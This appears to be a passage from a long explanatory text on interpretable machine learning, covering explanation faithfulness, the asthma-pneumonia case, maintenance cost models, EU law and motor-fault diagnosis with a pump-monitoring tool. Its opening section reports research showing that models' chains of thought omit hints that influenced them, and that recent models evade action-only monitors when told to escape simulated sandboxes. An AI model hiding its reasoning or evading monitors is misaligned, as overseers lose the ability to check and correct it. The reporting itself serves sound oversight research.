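A language model can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Many models now write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it may not match how the model reached the answer, like the contradictory explanations that Camburu found.

Circuit tracing has revealed one clear mismatch between how a model computed an answer and how it explained that answer. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

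Researchers usually test a model's written reasons without looking inside the model. For example, they cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need those steps. Anthropic tried this in 2023 and found that the results varied widely between tasks, and that larger models often depended less on what they had written.

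In another test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. When Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the chain of thought gave other reasons for the new answer.

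Those percentages may not apply to harder problems. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that when a task required written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. A chain of thought could therefore reveal a dangerous plan even if it is an incomplete explanation.

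This protection depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and that need is shrinking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reasoning that people can read.

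## When an explanation is worth more than extra accuracy

Rules, scores and written reasons all leave out part of what a network does. Anyone who needs the whole account may have to use an interpretable model instead, which may be wrong more often. People who accept that risk tend to rely on one of three claims. The first is that explanations help people act better. For example, a mechanic who knows that the bearing set off the warning doesn't have to strip down the whole motor. The second is that explanations expose faults in a model that its test score doesn't show. The third is that whoever uses the system owes an explanation to the people its decisions affect, even if the explanation improves nothing.

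These claims need different kinds of evidence. If explanations help people act better, the improvement can be measured in repair bills or patients' health. Hidden faults worry people because the usual measurements miss them. Whether a person is owed an explanation is a moral and legal question, which doesn't arise when the decision is about a motor.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a hidden fault comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The US has over three million pneumonia cases a year, according to slides from Brunel University (2018). Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues published the project's comparison of methods in 1997. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project's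 most accurate models were never used on patients.

The measure was *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, which is a wide margin.

The team was also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read its rules. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, yet they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked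 so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to choose who could stay at home would pick asthmatics, who had survived because of that treatment.

The networks had learned from the same records, so the team assumed they had picked up the same pattern about asthma. The team could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same false pattern about asthma but stored it in a single weight that anyone could change.

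Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those hospitals had rushed their other asthmatics to intensive care too. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that a model scores higher on the test set when it learns such patterns.

The case is slightly weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but nobody found it inside one. The loss of accuracy also varied. On a second set of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

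Caruana and colleagues went back to that second set with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few surfaces for pairs of inputs. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, in which every curve $f_j$ is a straight line. A doctor can see from the curve for age how much each year adds to the risk. The model with 46 inputs and 10 pairs reached an AUC of 0.857. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two kinds of model made from many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. So on these patients, a readable model did about as well as the other models.

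The interpretable model had learned the asthma pattern too, and a doctor could delete that term or redraw its curve. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that prompt treatment was again the reason, and would edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

People noticed all of these patterns because they looked medically wrong. Reading a model helps less when a distorted pattern looks right. For example, if treatment had halved the extra risk from cancer, the model would still show cancer raising risk, and no doctor would have a reason to object.

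### What a cheaper repair is worth

*Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) puts a monetary value on better action. In predictive maintenance, a model predicts that a machine will fail so that a crew can service it first. Let $f$ be the cost of an unexpected failure and $m$ the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. The model correctly predicts $TP$ failures, misses $FN$ and raises $FP$ false alarms.

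Each failure it catches saves $f - m$, and each false alarm wastes $m$. The system pays for itself if

$$TP\,(f-m) > FP \cdot m, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The fraction on the right is the *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct. If maintenance costs half as much as a failure, more than half of the warnings have to be correct.

To compare two models, Hughes and colleagues divide each one's saving by that of a perfect predictor that gives no explanations. The perfect predictor saves $f - m$ on every real failure. An explanation enters the calculation as cheaper maintenance: the crew goes straight to the bearing, and the job costs only a share $a$ of what it did before. The ratio is then

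$$\frac{TP\,(f - am) - FP \cdot am}{(TP+FN)(f-m)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $(TP+FN)\,f$ gives

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{recall} - a\,r\,(\text{recall} + FR)}{1-r}$$

where $r = m/f$ and $FR$ is the number of false alarms per real failure. (The false-alarm rate counts them per sound motor instead.) A value of 1 matches the perfect predictor. A model with very good explanations can score above 1, because its repairs cost less.

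Suppose a black box has a recall of 0.95 and an $FR$ of 0.05, while a readable model has a recall of 0.85 and an $FR$ of 0.20. A failure costs €10,000, maintenance costs €5,000, and 100 motors are about to fail. The black box saves €5,000 on each of 95 motors and wastes €5,000 on each of 5 false alarms, for a net saving of €450,000. A perfect predictor would save €500,000, so the black box has a value of 0.90. The readable model saves €325,000 if its explanations don't help. To match the black box, its explanations would have to cut the cost of each maintenance job by about 24%.

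The cut it needs depends heavily on $r$:

| Maintenance cost ÷ failure cost ($r$) | Value of the black box | Value of the readable model if explanations save nothing | Cut in maintenance cost needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Impossible |

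When $r$ is below 0.10, the readable model costs more than the black box even if its explanations make maintenance free. It misses ten more failures, which cost $10f$. Its explanations could save at most the black box's whole maintenance bill, which is $100m$ for 100 jobs. If $m$ is less than a tenth of $f$, $100m$ is less than $10f$.

On this measure, very costly failures favour the more accurate model, which contradicts the usual view that explanations matter most where failures cost most. Hughes and colleagues found a similar limit in simulated data on 300 components. Their less accurate model needed a 37% cut in maintenance costs to match the more accurate one when $r$ was 0.5, and could not match it at all when $r$ was below 0.22.

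When failures are costly, though, the advantage comes from missing fewer of them, not from accuracy in general. Suppose the readable model also catches 95 failures but raises 30 false alarms instead of 5. It then needs a cut of 20% whatever the value of $r$, and the lower limit disappears. An engineer can often lower a model's warning threshold to catch more failures, but the model will then raise more false alarms.

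The formula also assumes that every false alarm costs as much as full maintenance. In practice, a crew would usually inspect the motor first and find nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues give a version for this case, and if an inspection costs a tenth as much as maintenance, the cut needed at an $r$ of 0.5 falls from 24% to 13%. However, the comparison assumes that the black box comes with no explanation. If attribution scores made its repairs 10% cheaper, the readable model would need a cut of 33%. The least certain number is $a$, which Hughes and colleagues leave the user to supply. They didn't observe any crews to find out what an explanation saves.

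### Adding hidden faults to the calculation

The formula uses recall and false alarms measured on a test set, so it doesn't account for faults that the test set shares with the training data. The important fault in the pneumonia project was of this kind.

We can roughly correct for this. Let a failure still cost €10,000 but maintenance only €500, so that $r$ is 0.05 and the readable model can't come out ahead on repairs. Over 100 real failures, the black box saves €900,000 and the readable model €797,500. Now suppose the black box may have a hidden fault that would cut its recall in use from 95% to 50% and its savings to €472,500, and that people reading the readable model would find and fix any such fault. The readable model then saves more on average if the chance of a hidden fault is above 24%.

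Making failures even more expensive only lowers the figure to about 22%, because it raises the cost of both the readable model's extra misses and the hidden fault. So explanations can still be worth more than accuracy where failures are very expensive, but the reason would be that they help find hidden faults, not that they make repairs cheaper.

A probability of 24% seems modest for a model trained on records as distorted as the pneumonia ones, but it is probably far too high for one that has run for years beside the machines it monitors. The probability can't be estimated from test scores, or from experience where failures are too rare to test for.

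This calculation depends most on the size of the accuracy gap. If the readable model missed only one more failure in a hundred, with no extra false alarms, a 2% chance of a hidden fault would be enough to justify choosing it.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models may be as accurate as black boxes, and calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The argument mainly concerns tables of meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or a motor's temperature. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs far better than other methods on images, though even there some forms of interpretability may not reduce accuracy.

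One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounts for cables dating back to the 1890s. When the data were held constant, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models' results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which brought significant improvements. The most accurate models the team found were short and readable.

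Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned three rules that did about as well on data from one Florida county. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and 18 to 20 years old,
- 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

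CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Searches like this are very hard in the worst case, but this one took under a minute. However, the example is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it instead of keeping it secret.

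Rudin also thinks that explaining a black box afterwards is a mistake. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and if explanations match only 90% of the time, a user can't tell which tenth to distrust. This is a strong argument against rules or trees that stand in for a whole network, but it doesn't apply to narrower statements. "The warning would have stayed off at a normal temperature" can be exactly true of a network without being able to replace it, and so can each of the rules that Thrun's program proved.

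Until recently, comparisons of models mostly supported Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

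The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Two methods did best at predicting quantities: symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a descendant of Caruana's additive model. No method led consistently on yes-or-no predictions. A company that has tried only one decision tree therefore knows little about what readable models can do.

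On some tasks, an interpretable model still performs about as well as a black box. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for the EBM, against 0.8439 and 0.8440 for two leading black boxes. Both differences are well within the 0.005 margin the study set in advance. The EBM also took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while one of the black boxes took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

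Averaged over many tasks, though, a gap has opened. It comes from *tabular foundation models*, large networks that have trained on many other tables beforehand. They take a new table as input and fill in the missing answers without adjusting their weights. TabArena, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes, tests models on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. It rates them by Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of doing better on a given dataset. *TabAbax* (2026) gives these results from November 2026:

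| Model | Elo | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (many combined trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 33.8% |

These ratings imply that CatBoost, a typical black box of Rudin's time, would beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. The last column is more useful, because Elo reflects how often a model wins but not by how much. If the best model's error on the pneumonia data were 20.6% lower than the additive model's, the AUC would rise from 0.857 to about 0.886. This estimate is probably too high, because the column compares each model with whichever of 99 entries did best on each dataset.

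Rudin would object that a benchmark fixes the data in advance, whereas the gains in New York came from improving the data. That is fair, but the same team could use a simple model to find problems in the data, fix them, and then train a large network on the cleaned data. Fixed benchmarks can't show which model would then be more accurate.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule looks more useful now that the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model varies so much, because it would show the size of that gap, and the choice of model largely depends on it.

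### The case for accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Where people know little about causes, London trusts careful testing more than a plausible story. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model means missed diagnoses and needless tests.

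London also offers a different reading of the pneumonia case, in which the networks may have correctly predicted who would die *under normal hospital care*. Those predictions would help find patients who need more care than they usually get, and would be wrong only as a guide to who could safely stay at home. Nobody could determine that from the records for any patient, asthmatic or not, because every recorded outcome reflected some treatment. London recommends restricting each system to the tasks on which people have validated it.

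Caruana accepts part of this, and the 2022 slides describe the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The disagreement is about how people find out that a model doesn't suit its task. Someone could have asked how the hospitals had treated their patients without looking at any model, but the project's doctors worked out the problem after they saw the rule. Still, London is right that correcting the asthma term leaves every less obvious distortion in place, and a tidy set of curves may encourage doctors to read every curve as showing a cause.

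The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because doctors judged aspirin by its effect on patients, whereas a model's test score measures agreement with old records. London knows this and asks for trials that compare a system with standard care. But somebody still has to decide whether such a trial is safe to start. The pneumonia team faced that decision, since the networks were strong candidates for a clinical trial. Running a network alongside the doctors without showing them its predictions wouldn't have helped the team decide, because the asthmatics would have gone to intensive care as usual and survived, and the network's predictions would have looked excellent.

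London limits the argument to fields where people don't understand the causes well. In structural engineering, by contrast, engineers can justify a bridge from what they know about loads and materials. Motors, aircraft and reactors are more like bridges than patients in this respect. An engineer can check an explanation of a motor warning against the physics of bearings, which makes it better evidence than a similar explanation in medicine. So someone who agrees with London about hospitals could still want readable models in a power station.

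### A debt to the person affected

So far, the case for explanations has been that they lead to better results, as in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, where no patient asks for one. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch start instead from the relationship between doctor and patient. They argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least an initial obligation to follow their advice. But patient-centred medicine expects doctor and patient to decide together, and they can't discuss the reasons for advice that neither of them understands.

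More concretely, an explanation lets people contest a decision. Rudin points out that clerks make typing errors when they enter the answers for COMPAS. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A defendant who knows which entries counted can check them for mistakes. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

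An explanation can help someone challenge a decision only if it is faithful to how the model made that decision. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so a second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its outputs using race and generate the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The defendant would then challenge the use of race, which the first model had not used, and leave a mistake in the criminal record uncorrected.

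But the same person also has an interest in a correct decision. Someone having a stroke might gladly give up the explanation for a better chance of a correct diagnosis. Several research groups have asked the public about this choice.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. In four situations, the jurors chose among three systems, ranging from a less accurate one that gave explanations to a more accurate one that did not. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Their reasons included that explanations could help people learn how to do better next time and help humans notice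 bias.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports a similar result from seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but those were also the conditions in which they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. These results are compatible because people want more of both when the stakes are high.

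A Danish survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug et al., 2021), points the other way. Its 1,027 adult respondents chose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital AI systems that differed in six respects. Whether a doctor kept final responsibility for the decision carried 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explainability 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy, the severity of the disease and the type of decision shared the remaining 11%. A larger survey of hospital patients in 43 countries (Busch et al., 2025) also found that about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate.

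The wording probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In a survey like the Danish one, how much each property seems to matter depends on the range the researchers offer, so accuracy will look unimportant if the options differ only slightly in it. "Slightly less accurate" also sounds minor to someone who isn't thinking of particular patients, and the jurors had five days to think of them. The most informative result seems to be that the juries treated medicine and hiring differently. Doctors can usually confirm later whether a stroke diagnosis was right, whereas people disagree about who deserves a job, and a rejected applicant may want to dispute the standard itself.

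### General duties in EU law

In Europe, whether to explain a decision is partly a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that the law requires an explanation but not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be faithful.

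In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a formula was not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A post hoc explanation can therefore satisfy the law if it describes what the system really did.

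The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation that uses the system | A design transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits |
| 14 | The people who supervise it | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop it |
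| 86 | A person whom a decision harms | A clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of that decision |

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Articles 13 and 14 are mainly meant to help people act better and find hidden faults, and Article 86 covers the duties of a system's user to other people.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants,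 and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

The position of Article 86 is less clear because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems. But it depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027. It also covers only the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A patient whose scan goes through an AI diagnostic device would usually have to rely on the GDPR or medical law instead.

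## Predicting motor failure

A maintenance crew can't choose a repair just from a warning that a motor will soon fail. A worn bearing needs replacing, damaged insulation may mean rewinding the motor, and a motor straining against a blocked pump may have nothing wrong with it. These jobs need different parts and skills, and some need a much longer shutdown. The engineer usually has hours or days to decide, which leaves time to read an explanation.

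A black-box network can also identify which part is failing. If engineers have enough records of each fault, they can train the network with one output for bearing faults and another for winding faults, without having to understand its weights. They then need an explanation only to check the predicted fault before stopping the machine. Explanation matters more when a fault is too rare to train a separate output for it.

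### Two faults that raise the current

In *Using a Neural/Fuzzy System to Extract Heuristic Knowledge of Incipient Faults*, Goode and Chow (1995) wanted to detect bearing wear and failing winding insulation early, without opening the motor. Existing methods all had drawbacks. Vibration analysis required sensors so expensive that it was usually worthwhile only for motors above 100 horsepower. Oil samples had to go to a laboratory. Testing the insulation's resistance meant taking the motor out of service. Another method inferred the motor's condition from a mathematical model, but accurate models are hard to build and become less accurate as the motor ages.

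The detector used only the motor's current and speed. A worn bearing slows the rotor and makes the motor draw more current. When insulation fails, neighbouring turns of the winding short together, which also raises the current, but the speed stays high. A high current therefore indicates a fault, and the speed helps identify which one.

The physics behind this is a balance of torques. At a steady speed $\omega$,

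$$T_e(N) = B\omega + T_\ell$$

where $T_e$ is the torque the motor produces, $N$ is the number of working turns in the winding, $B$ measures friction, and $T_\ell$ is the load. Bearing wear raises $B$ and insulation failure lowers $N$. Goode and Chow simulated motors with equations of this kind instead of measuring real ones, because simulation gave them a more controlled set of data. The current ran from 3 to 14 amps and the speed from about 1,340 to 1,800 revolutions per minute, and they rescaled both to run from 0 to 1.

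Earlier work by Chow and others had shown that a standard network could detect faults in a running motor using cheap sensors. But Goode and Chow wanted a global explanation of the conditions under which faults occur as well as a correct diagnosis, and they couldn't get that explanation from a standard network's weights.

### A network built from rules

They combined the network with *fuzzy logic*, in which a reading can belong to a category to some degree. On the rescaled range, a current of 1.0 is very high, 0.8 is reasonably high and 0.4 is not high.

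The detector has two parts. In the first, one small network converts the current into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and another does the same for the speed. The second part has nine units, one for each combination, such as "current low and speed high". Each unit connects to the outputs "good", "fair" and "bad". If the weight from "current low and speed high" to "good" is positive and the other two are negative, the rule is that a motor with low current and high speed has a good bearing.

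The signs can be read this way because of how training changes the weights. For a combination unit with activity $o_j$ and an output unit with activity $o_k$, the change is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t_k - o_k)\,(o_k - o_k^2)\,o_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $t_k$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the others. Everything except $(t_k - o_k)$ is positive, so the weight rises when the verdict is right and falls when it is wrong. With a step size of 0.5, an output of 0.6 and a combination active at 0.8, it rises by 0.038 or falls by 0.058. Over many cases, each combination should end up with a single positive weight.

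This works best when only one combination is active. A current halfway between medium and high activates several combinations, and then the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. The nine rules therefore simplify the network, although they match it much more closely than most extracted rules match theirs.

Goode and Chow started from their best guess at the rules and then looked for mistakes. They first held the rules fixed and trained only the part that defines "low", "medium" and "high". If a rule is wrong, training distorts these definitions to compensate, and the resulting curves usually make no sense to anyone who knows motors. The engineer then resets the curves, trains the rules and definitions together, and checks which rule's weights have moved the wrong way.

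The engineer corrects that rule and repeats the process until the curves make sense. To find any unnecessary rules that remain, the engineer resets the curves once more, trains both parts together, and removes any combination whose weights change sign. The engineer repeats this until training only increases the weights' magnitudes and no longer changes their signs.

The wrong rules that this method exposes are the engineers' own guesses. A standard network starts without rules, so it has none to correct. The readable design lets engineers discover that they have misunderstood the motor, which is useful but different from finding a hidden fault in a network.

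### What two inputs and a simulation leave out

Friction and load add up in the torque equation. At 180 radians per second, raising the friction coefficient $B$ by 0.001 requires as much extra torque as increasing the load by 0.18 newton-metres, and the current and speed are the same in both cases. Goode and Chow assumed that the load was known and constant, so their detector did not need to distinguish friction from load. On a motor driving a half-blocked pump, its rules could indicate a fault in a healthy bearing and still describe exactly how the network reached that diagnosis.

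Having only two inputs also makes the system easy to read, because an engineer can plot current against speed and shade the good, fair and bad regions by hand. Seven inputs with three levels each would give 2,187 combinations, too many to draw this way.

Even a perfect score on simulated motors would show only that the detector had recovered the regions its designers defined. Real motors have noisy sensors, changing loads and faults that the simulation's equations don't include.

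### A tool for real pump motors

Some of these problems appear in Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER*, a program that helps engineers diagnose the cooling-water pumps at nuclear plants. Its developers worked with the owner of two neighbouring sites in New Jersey, Salem and Hope Creek. The pumps supply the water that condenses steam from the turbine. Losing some of them cuts output, and losing more than half forces a shutdown, although they aren't part of the plant's safety systems.

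The most common fault at Salem is *waterbox fouling*, in which grass and debris from the Delaware River block the flow of cooling water. Fouling usually raises the motor's current even though the motor is sound. Goode and Chow's simulation did not include external causes like this. Besides current and speed, VIPER uses the temperatures of the two motor bearings and the winding, and the rise in water temperature across the condenser.

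VIPER shows a diagnosis, the model's confidence, a forecast for each reading, how unusual the reading is compared with the past, and LIME or Shapley scores. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a random forest, a support vector model and a neural network vote.

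In one test, a pump had a faulty diffuser, a part that guides the water. The forest and the neural network identified the fault correctly, while the third model predicted fouling. According to LIME, the forest gave the most weight to the inboard bearing's temperature, which was between 90.56 and 107.91°F. The network gave the most weight to the rise in water temperature, which counted *against* a diffuser fault. The two models' reasons differed, and neither reason explains how a damaged diffuser would produce these readings. The records include only 502 hours of diffuser faults, about three weeks, so the temperature range might partly reflect the weather in those weeks.

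An earlier report, from 2022, contains a clearer case. Idaho National Laboratory used LIME to explain why a random forest predicted fouling with 82% confidence. The main reason was an exceptionally high rise in water temperature, which makes physical sense. But a cool outboard bearing also counted towards fouling. The bearing's temperature follows the seasons, and fouling is more common in winter, so the model was probably using the bearing's temperature as a proxy for outdoor temperature. An engineer who took the explanation literally might have inspected a healthy bearing. But it gave the model's developers a useful clue, and the report suggests adding outdoor temperature as an input.

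VIPER can also check whether a case resembles the data its models were trained on. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) show why this matters in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*. They trained models to predict a pump motor's winding temperature and tested them on conditions outside the training data. A random forest's "95%" ranges contained the true temperature in 43% of the cases nearest to the training data and in only 4% of the farthest. However, when the 2024 version of VIPER ran on four test cases, the check classed none of them as familiar, not even an ordinary healthy pump, so it couldn't help an engineer decide which of those diagnoses to distrust.

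### Readable models on the same pumps

The 2023 report also compared six kinds of model on fouling at Salem, using hourly records from 2009 to 2020. Walker and colleagues tried 1,000 settings for each kind and tested the models on pumps they hadn't been trained on. The table gives the median recall on fouled hours as the ratio of healthy to fouled hours in the training data increased.

| Model | 1 healthy hour per fouled hour | 2 | 3 | 5 |
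|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 98% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Bayesian model | 94% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Linear model | 88% | 71% | 80% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the most similar past cases) | 81% | 91% | 71% | 48% |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| Neural network | 97% | 96% | 97% | 82% |

A decision tree did as well as the black boxes when the data was balanced. Even when Walker and colleagues trained it on a single pair of pumps and tested it on the other five pairs, its recall was 95%, against 94% for the neural network. Making the network larger did not clearly improve its results. This fits Rudin's view that readable models can compete when the inputs are few and meaningful.

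With five healthy hours for each fouled one, the tree's performance dropped sharply, far more than that of the black boxes. But these results are medians over many settings, which are a poor guide to the best tree, the one an engineer would use. The search also appears to have stopped the trees from dividing any group smaller than a set share of the data, between 10% and 50%. That keeps a tree short but makes a minority of fouled hours hard to separate. In any case, an engineer can balance the training data by leaving out some healthy hours.

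The larger weakness is that the comparison measured only recall. A system that gives a warning every hour has a recall of 100%. Walker and colleagues say they chose recall partly to reduce false alarms, but recall doesn't count them. Healthy hours are much more common than fouled ones, so crews could be visiting many sound pumps even if the false-alarm rate is small. The table doesn't show which model would cause the fewest of these visits.

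### Explanations from a language model

In 2024 Walker and colleagues added language models that answer questions about the screen and search old maintenance records. The search is probably more useful, because an engineer can open the records it finds and check the answer. When asked about the effects of a particular power unit failing, the model found a work order about such a failure, listed the components that had lost power, and gave the recommended repair.

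Its descriptions of the screen were less reliable. The label "DT" stands for differential temperature, the rise in water temperature that matters most for detecting fouling. The model expanded the label to "Decision Tree" in one answer and "Digital Thermometer" in another. It also described a panel that did not exist. When it explained a LIME chart, it named two different readings as the strongest sign of an unhealthy pump.

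VIPER uses an automatic checker to colour each sentence by how well a reference text supports it. Walker and colleagues tested the checker on general questions about maintenance. People agreed with 77% of its "supported" labels, so an engineer who trusted every green sentence would accept quite a few unsupported ones.

### What the users said, and what nobody measured

The laboratory has asked several groups of people about the tool:

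| Study | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Maintenance analysts | Chose whether to carry out or delay cleaning, while thinking aloud |
| 2023 | 32 visitors to a nuclear conference | Saw a simplified version and answered a survey |
| 2024, staff event | 14 to 24 plant employees, depending on the question | Watched a demonstration of 2–5 minutes and gave opinions |
| 2024, usability study | 7 people with some experience of maintenance work or its software | Explored the screen for 30–60 minutes with a researcher at the controls |

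The analysts in 2022 treated the model as one source among several. They trusted it more readily after checking other information, and they wanted its reasoning to resemble their own. In response, the developers added more of each reading's history to the screen.

At the conference, 28 of the 32 visitors agreed that seeing the important readings made them more comfortable with the recommendation. But only 11 would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm, and only 7 would trust the model if it contradicted their own conclusion. Most of the visitors probably weren't people who would use VIPER at work.

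The plant employees mostly wanted more information. Some asked for the normal limits of each reading and an estimate of the time left before failure, which LIME scores don't provide. In the usability study, most participants used the scores to check the diagnosis, as the designers had intended, and six of the seven correctly identified the diagnosis. Participants rated the screen's ease of use at an average of 5.2 out of 7. Farber and Agarwal (2024) call such feedback essential for plants to adopt AI, and it led to a better screen.

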